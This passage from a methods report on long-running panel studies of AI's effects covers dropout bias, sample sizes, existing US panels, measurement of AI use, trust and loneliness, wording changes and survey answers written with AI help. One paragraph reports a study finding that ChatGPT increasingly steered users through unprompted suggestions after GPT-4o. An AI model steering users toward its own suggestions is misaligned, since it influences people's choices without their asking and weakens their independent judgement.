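At the first survey, those who returned tended to report lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. Among those who returned, 52% were single, compared with 41% of the original group. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had completed on Prolific, the website the researchers used for recruitment. Nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active there, so the researchers could not contact them.

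If unhappy people are more likely to take part in the next survey, average well-being can fall between surveys without anyone becoming less happy. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a real decline by comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones. But this does not help if what happened to people between surveys affects whether they take part again.

Suppose 200 heavy users start with the same well-being, and chatbots then lower it by one point for 100 of them and leave the others unchanged. The true average loss is 0.5 points. If 20 of the harmed users and 50 of the others answer the follow-up survey, the study finds an average loss of 0.29 points, and researchers could not detect the error from the first survey.

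Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results using a statistical model of who returned. They acknowledge that this cannot eliminate bias from things they did not measure. The model relies partly on the number of Prolific tasks each person had done. For the adjustment to work, that number must affect who returns but have no other link to well-being, which is doubtful if people who do many online tasks also spend more time alone.

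A long-running study should keep its own record of members' addresses and of relatives who can help find them. It should also keep following people who give up AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with 108 participants. Small losses at each wave add up, so a study that keeps 90% of its members each time has 59% left after five more waves, and one that keeps 80% has only 33%.

### How many people to recruit

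Testing whether AI affects young and old people differently takes a far larger sample than measuring its average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains why. If N people are split evenly between treatment and control, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. Estimating the difference in effect between two equal-sized age groups means comparing four groups of N/4 people, so the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

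The ChatGPT experiment by Zhao and colleagues had 625 participants. The estimated effect on loneliness was −0.099 standard deviations (p = 0.028), which implies a standard error of about 0.045. The difference in effect between the younger and older halves of the sample would have a standard error of about 0.09.

Suppose the true effects are −0.15 for the young and −0.05 for the old, a difference of 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers need a standard error 2.8 times smaller than the difference, or about 0.036. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the required number is

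625 × (0.09 / 0.036)² ≈ 4,000

With 625 people, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 20%, and estimates that did reach statistical significance would tend to exaggerate it. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 16,000 people. Checking whether an age difference had changed by 0.10 between two experiments would also take about 16,000, with 8,000 in each.

The figure of 4,000 assumes the same dropout and repeated measurements as in the original experiment. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness before the experiment and four times during it, which made their estimate more precise. With a single measurement at the end, Gelman's formula gives about 12,500.

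Within the panel itself, retesting the same people also lets researchers detect smaller differences without a larger sample. Suppose they test 1,000 people from each of two cohorts at each of two waves, two years apart, and compare how much the cohorts changed. With new people at each wave, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. If they retest the same people and the two scores correlate at 0.8, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.08.

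### Panels that could carry the study

Several American panels already ask about AI.

| Panel | Members | AI questions so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Youth Panel | Ages 12 to 21 | Homework use, school rules, worries about critical thinking | Recruits after many children have started using AI |
| Understanding America Study | Adults, and teenagers from their households | Teenagers' use, attitudes, school rules and perceived effects | Too few teenagers |
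| AmeriSpeak | Adults, and teenagers from their households | Adults' use at home and work, trust, expected effect on society | Low response among teenagers |
| American Trends Panel | Adults | Chatbot use, expected effect on society | No children |

RAND launched the American Youth Panel in 2024, recruiting young people and their parents from a sample of addresses, and can survey roughly 2,000 members at a time. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports answers to some questions that RAND has already repeated. The share of middle-school pupils who worried that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December. Schwartz points out that pupils' belief in this harm does not prove it, and a study of thinking would have to add tests. The December survey had 1,214 respondents, according to MeriTalk SLG, which is less than a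 third of the 4,000 needed for the experiment above.

The Understanding America Study and AmeriSpeak, which NORC runs, are better suited to following people into adulthood, because both invite teenagers to join their adult panels at 18. They can also link teenagers' answers to those of their parents. But the Understanding America Study had only 604 teenagers in February 2026, and 385 of the 533 it invited answered its AI survey. AmeriSpeak invites parents to nominate new teenagers every two months, according to NORC. In one of its teenage surveys, 26.3% of the sampled households had joined the panel, 78% of those had stayed, and 50.1% of the invited teenagers finished the survey. The product of these rates is NORC's overall response rate, 10.3%.

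AmeriSpeak's adult surveys could already be used to test one claim about generations. In November 2025, 42% of people aged 30 to 44 had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 55% of those aged 18 to 29 and of those aged 45 to 59. NORC suggests that people in their thirties and early forties are old enough to remember technology bubbles bursting. If that explains their lower trust, the low point in trust should be at ages of about 40 to 54 in 2035. If it is still at ages 30 to 44, an age effect is more likely.

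Pew's American Trends Panel is useful for studying adults' attitudes, and Pew's 2026 survey was several times larger than NORC's. But Pew would need to keep its question wording fixed.

Older household and ageing panels have measurements from before chatbots, which a new study cannot get. The American National Longitudinal Surveys have followed children from before adolescence into adulthood since 1986. The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing follows people through later life, and the British data that Orben and colleagues used include yearly answers from young people since 2011. Adding questions about AI and repeating the old tests unchanged would let researchers look for changes in trend after 2022. But most members of these panels grew up before chatbots, so the panels cannot replace a new group of nine-year-olds.

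The most practical plan is to recruit those nine-year-olds from households already in AmeriSpeak and the Understanding America Study, add a separate sample of schools with known AI rules, and give the same tests in the older panels. Everyone should take the tests the same way, because if one panel tests people online and another sends an interviewer, a difference between their members could come from the testing method.

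## What to record at each wave

At the first wave, researchers need to decide which explanations they will later want to tell apart and record the data needed to do so. A fifteen-year-old can say today which chatbot she uses and what her school allows, but by 2035 she will have forgotten most of this, and researchers will no longer be able to test how she wrote at fifteen.

### Dates and life stages

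The month and year of a person's birth, first AI use and interview are among the most useful items to record, and the easiest to collect. Researchers can use them to calculate the person's age, time since adoption and age at first use. The interview month also helps separate seasonal changes from longer trends, since students may use AI less in the holidays.

Asking when people started using AI is much better than asking how long they have used it. In the survey for *Safety Nudges* (2026), the longest answer option was "More than 2 years". In mid-2026, that covered both people who started when ChatGPT came out and people who started eighteen months later, and by 2030 it will cover nearly everyone.

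Registration dates can help people remember, as in the Chinese county, but Strömberg and colleagues note that some chatbots work in a web browser without an account. People may also register long before they use AI regularly. Researchers should therefore ask participants when they first tried AI and when they began using it every week and, with participants' consent, check both answers against the dates in their chat histories.

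Researchers should record separately when people leave school, start a job, become parents or retire. If pupils stop using a chatbot to write essays in the month they leave school, whether they are sixteen or nineteen, life stage explains the change better than age does. Standard questions can miss such differences. The employment question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has no separate answer for students, so researchers cannot use it alone to tell jobless students from other jobless people of the same age.

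### What counts as using AI

People understand "AI" in different ways. When Pew Research Center asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction and 7% images or videos. The questionnaire for the Knowledge Media Research Center's *Evolution of AI perceptions* avoids some of this confusion by telling respondents that AI includes ChatGPT, similar systems and voice assistants such as Siri. A long-running study should also describe what the software does, because product names will become outdated.

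| What to record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and whether the person pays | A change in the person and a change in the product |
| Purpose | More use of AI and use for different things |
| Whether AI replaced or supported the person's own effort | Ghostwriting and tutoring |
| Use by family, friends and classmates | Effects of one's own use and of living among users |
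| Exposure people did not choose | People without AI and people who only avoid chatbots |

It matters which AI product people use, because a product's behaviour can change between versions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed donated conversations and found that the number in which people followed a suggestion the chatbot had made unprompted quadrupled over the period. This kind of steering became more prominent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A study that recorded only how often people used ChatGPT would miss the change. Many users do not know which version they have, but researchers can often work it out from the product, the subscription and the date.

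*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes the limitations that result from leaving out such details. Students could use paid models through their university or choose other products, and the researchers did not track which they used. Their five-point frequency scale also could not distinguish one long, careful session from several quick questions.

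To find out whether AI replaced someone's effort, researchers can borrow wording from *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself". For schoolwork, they could ask who wrote the first draft. If they recruit whole classes, they can measure classmates' AI use from the classmates' own answers.

Many people who don't use chatbots still read text written by AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries above search results and 49% said they used chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues report that the figures for people aged 65 and over were 38% and 23%, so at least 15% of that age group, or nearly a fifth of its non-users, did the same.

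Another 10% of all adults were unsure whether they read them. Browsing records can help, but they have gaps too. Participants in a Pew Research Center (2025) browsing study had to install software on their personal devices, so the records could miss what they saw on work computers.

### Self-reports, donated chats and usage logs

People can roughly estimate how much they use AI. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study in which the public's estimates correlated moderately with their browsing records. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a thesis, compared survey answers with exported chats at group level and also found that self-reports give a workable idea of how much people use ChatGPT.

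Predictions about future use are less reliable. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%. They expected to use it on 20% of easy tasks but used it on 38%.

People are also poor at describing what they use AI for. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people to rank their uses of AI for personal questions, then analysed about 140,000 of their messages. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent type of use. Participants left out one of their three most common uses, or ranked it near the bottom, 49% of the time when it involved asking AI for a judgement, a decision or finished wording, and 19% of the time when it supported their own thinking. Some of the mismatch between rankings and messages may have arisen because the classifying software applied the categories differently from how participants understood them, although 92% of participants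 agreed that the resulting report was accurate.

No single correction would fix the errors in self-reports. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research by Ernala and colleagues in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site but underestimated their visits. Errors may also differ between the groups a study compares. Two weeks after the ChatGPT experiment, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the one-day group. In the logs that 326 participants shared with Zhao and colleagues, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The logs were too imprecise to show that the self-reports were wrong, but they do not confirm such a large difference.

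Donated chats can give a biased and incomplete picture of AI use. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who donated their histories were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and had lower well-being. A history also covers only one product. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories, but about three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month.

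Companies can link survey answers to usage without asking people to download anything, as in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). That study's survey data include only ChatGPT users who chose to answer a pop-up survey.

Long chat histories can show how the same person's use changes. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the odds that a personal question was a request for a judgement, a decision or finished wording rose by about 40% a year within individuals. Changes in who donated their chats can't explain this rise, but the donors were getting older and more experienced while chatbots changed. The rise is therefore α + π + τ in the earlier notation, not a pure period effect.

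Researchers also need to plan how they will classify chats in later years. Cheng and colleagues protected privacy by keeping only labels, dates and summary figures. A panel that did this could not relabel old chats from its own records, so if it switched to better classifying software in 2031, the change in labels could look like a change in use. The panel could avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the original software to label later chats, or by asking donors to export their whole history again and relabelling all of it.

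The most practical approach is to ask everyone a few questions, invite them to donate their chats, and use the donated chats to estimate the errors in people's answers at each age. *Safety Nudges* asks people to look over the past month's chats before estimating their daily messages, which is a simple improvement. However, its highest answer is "More than 20", and a study should ask for a number instead. Cheng's donors roughly doubled their messages every year, and at that rate someone who sends ten a day would pass twenty in just over a year, after which the survey would miss any further growth.

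### Tests without AI

Self-ratings suit subjective matters such as confidence, but they cannot replace tests. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, found limited agreement between self-reports and objective tests. A panel should therefore test writing, reading and reasoning under supervision, on paper or on a device without AI. It could also include a similar task with AI allowed, since someone may write worse alone but produce better work with AI.

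Some test items should stay secret and unchanged for decades so that researchers can compare fifteen-year-olds in 2027 and 2047. Researchers should still examine each item separately. For example, podcast speakers used "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release, so a vocabulary question about that word could become easier without people's wider vocabulary improving.

Marking standards can change as well. Researchers should keep a sample of essays from the first wave and mix them with new essays at every later wave, without telling the markers which are which. If the old essays receive lower marks than before, the markers have become stricter.

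Practice can raise scores because people remember the questions or because they get used to the kind of task. To measure the effect of memory, researchers can prepare two equally difficult versions of the test. At the second wave, they randomly assign half the members to the version they took before and half to the other version. If scores rise by 5 points with the same version and 3 with the other, remembering the questions added about 2 points. The other 3 could come from familiarity with the task or from real improvement. The group that skips a test, described earlier, can help separate the two. Researchers should make these comparisons separately for each age group, because a larger practice gain among teenagers could look like faster development.

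### Contact and trust

How lonely people feel and how many people they see can change independently. Zhao and colleagues measured both, using a standard loneliness scale and eleven short daily surveys in which participants reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. The two-week break from AI increased the number of interactions. Its average effect on time spent socialising was not statistically significant, but the effect grew over the two weeks.

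A panel could ask members to keep such a diary for a week at each wave, in the same season each time. The diary should have separate lines for contact in person, by phone, by text and with chatbots. Without the chatbot line, some people may count a chatbot as company, and researchers would miss a shift from friends to software.

Each wave should include several questions about trust, because trust in one group or institution can change while trust in another stays the same. According to Pew, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% between 2024 and 2026, while the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%. The questions should cover trust in other people, in named institutions such as courts and newspapers, and in AI.

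NORC asks how much people trust "the information provided by AI" in general. Researchers could ask something more specific, such as whether people would trust a chatbot to tell them a safe dose of a medicine. Even then, greater trust in 2035 could be a sensible response to better chatbots. To separate changes in how readily people believe chatbots from changes in the chatbots themselves, researchers could show people the same archived answers at every wave, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept.

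### Checking that a question keeps its meaning

Suppose a panel measures trust in AI with five questions, one of which asks whether AI gives accurate answers. Researchers can compare people from different years who gave the same answers to the other four. If 60% of them say AI is accurate in 2027 and 80% do in 2033, answers to that question have changed relative to the others. People may understand the question differently, or AI may have become more accurate without gaining their trust in other ways. The total score would combine this change with any change in the other four answers, so researchers should also compare the years using only those four questions. The same check works between age groups.

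Comparing answers to the five questions won't reveal a shift in meaning that affects all of them equally, because the answers will still agree with one another. It can help to have people rate an imaginary person as well as themselves. For example, researchers might describe Anna, who follows a chatbot's medical advice without checking it, and ask how much she trusts AI on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose fifteen-year-olds and seventy-year-olds both rate their own trust at 5, but the teenagers rate Anna at 4 and the older people rate her at 7. The teenagers see themselves as more trusting than Anna, while the older people see themselves as less trusting. This method works only if both groups understand Anna's behaviour in the same way, which interviewers can check by asking a few people to explain their answers.

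### How a new question can imitate a period effect

Pew's figures for chatbot use come from two different questions.

| | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Have you ever used" a chatbot? | "Do you ever use" a chatbot? |
| Who answered it | People who had heard at least a little about chatbots | Everyone |
| Had heard nothing about chatbots | 28%, treated as non-users | 13% |
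| Said yes | 33% | 49% |

The two changes bias the measured rise in opposite directions. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 should have said yes in 2024 but might say no in 2026, which would make the rise look too small. Asking everyone could make the rise look too large, because some people may use a chatbot in an app without recognising the description "AI chatbot".

The rise was at least three percentage points. Even if all 13% who had heard nothing about chatbots said they used one, the other users would make up 36% of adults. Anyone who uses chatbots has used one at least once, so at least 36% would have said yes to the 2024 question, compared with 33% in 2024. The true rise was probably much larger, since few people who have heard nothing about chatbots are likely to say they use them.

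The limit is weaker for older people. Among those aged 65 and over, about 30% had heard nothing, more than the 23% who said they used chatbots, so the published figures alone cannot rule out that the whole rise in this age group came from asking more people, although that is very unlikely.

Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau surveyed American firms on whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%, without a matching surge in real use.

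Wording changes are especially damaging to age-period-cohort analysis. Researchers can normally identify a sudden jump in one year without knowing the age, period and cohort slopes, but a reworded question can produce the same kind of jump at every age. If the new wording affects older people's answers more, it can also look like an event that changed older people's behaviour.

A study that changes a question's wording can measure the effect of the change by asking both versions in the same wave, each to a random half of the sample. Suppose 40% say yes to the old wording in 2027. In 2029, 46% of one half say yes to the old wording and 52% of the other half say yes to the new one. The real rise is 6 points, and the new wording adds another 6. If the study had asked only the new version in 2029, it would have reported a rise of 12 points.

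Pew could easily compare the wordings "ever used" and "ever use", because it already divides its panel at random. In 2026, it asked one half about using Claude and the other half about using Gemini. With roughly 2,560 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference between wordings, before allowing for weighting, would be about 3 percentage points, or 5 to 6 for an age group a quarter of that size. Researchers should repeat the comparison at a later wave, since the gap between the two wordings will grow if more people try chatbots and give them up.

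### When AI answers the survey

A participant can also ask a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire. Sehgal and colleagues linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 study submissions on the recruitment website Prolific. ChatGPT helped with only 1% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the users had used it for at least one submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

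This is reassuring for surveys on Prolific, but AI use can be much more common among participants from other sources. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8% of participants recruited through Amazon's MTurk admitted using AI for the survey, while none from Prolific did. The 1% also doesn't include help from other chatbots.

Even if only a small share of participants get help from AI on a test, they can distort a study of AI use, because heavy users are more likely to get help. In the Prolific data, each standard deviation of additional daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds of assistance. Suppose AI adds 20 points to a score on an unsupervised test, and 10% of heavy users but only 1% of light users use it. This would raise the heavy users' average by 2 points and the light users' by 0.2, which could hide a real loss of 1.8 points among heavy users.

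Asking participants whether they have used AI on a study probably misses many cases. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true, so nobody could tell who had admitted to using AI. By comparing answers for lists with and without the statement about AI, the researchers estimated that 14% had used it. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users resembled the 408 workers who donated their chat histories, about 43% of the whole sample would have used ChatGPT on a study. The donors may have differed from other weekly users, but some people had probably forgotten using AI or preferred not to say.

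Software that detects AI-written text would not solve the problem either, because about half the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector does not check. People also had little financial reason to stop using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies that clearly banned AI.

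A panel should supervise its tests, record when people paste text, and ask at the end whether AI helped, promising that the answer will not affect payment. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, pasting and self-reports together flagged every answer that the researchers had suspected of AI help when they read it. Because a few people account for most of the AI help, a panel can also look for repeated signs from the same member across waves. It should report results with and without the flagged answers, because deleting them would remove more heavy AI users than light ones.

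### A calendar of other changes

Researchers should keep their own dated record of outside events, since participants will not remember them accurately.

| Cause | What to record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| School and workplace rules | The written rule, its start date and whether teachers or managers enforce it | Choosing not to use AI and having no permission |
| Prices | Cost of each plan and limits on free use | Greater interest and cheaper access |
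| Model releases | Date, new abilities and an archived copy where possible | Better products and more experienced users |
| News coverage | Number and tone of stories each week | Attitudes based on experience and on the news |
| The pandemic | Months of school closure for each pupil | Lost schooling and early contact with AI |
| Phones and social media | Age at first phone, and current hours of use | Effects of AI and of older technology |

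Exact dates help, but they do not always identify the cause. In the Chinese county, more pupils began using AI in September 2024 and January 2025, when DeepSeek released its V2.5 and R1 models. But Doubao, a rival chatbot, had major upgrades in August 2024 and January 2025, and the school year starts in September. Asking pupils which product they started with, and why, would help separate these explanations.

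### Ten minutes, or a dedicated study

The ten-minute set below could fit into an existing household panel. A dedicated study would collect everything in both columns. The times are rough estimates and should be piloted with both teenagers and older people.

| Subject | Ten-minute set | Add in a dedicated study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and life stage (1 minute) | Birth month, month of first weekly AI use, changes in school, work or family since the last wave | Exact month of each change, dates from accounts and chat histories |
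| AI use (2½ minutes) | Days used last week, main product and plan, main purpose, who did most of the work, AI search summaries, use by close friends | Short surveys every three months, donated chats, browsing records, answers from family and classmates |
| Thinking (2½ minutes) | A ten-word vocabulary quiz that never changes, with an interviewer where possible | Supervised writing, reading and reasoning tests in two versions, and one task with AI |
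| Contact (1½ minutes) | People spoken to yesterday, time spent with them, three questions on loneliness | A seven-day diary, full scales for loneliness and social support |
| Trust (1½ minutes) | One question each on other people, two institutions and AI for a named task | Several questions on each, imaginary people such as Anna, archived AI answers |
| Causes (½ minute) | The rule on AI at school or work | School documents, months of closure, phone and social media history |
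| Quality of answers (½ minute) | Whether AI helped with the survey | Records of pasted text, signs of AI help across waves |

Both kinds of study should keep a calendar of prices, releases and news, since it takes no survey time. If a panel has only five minutes, it should keep the dates and the questions on AI use, then choose one outcome and measure it properly. Other surveys can supply national trends in trust or loneliness, but not the month when a particular member started using AI.
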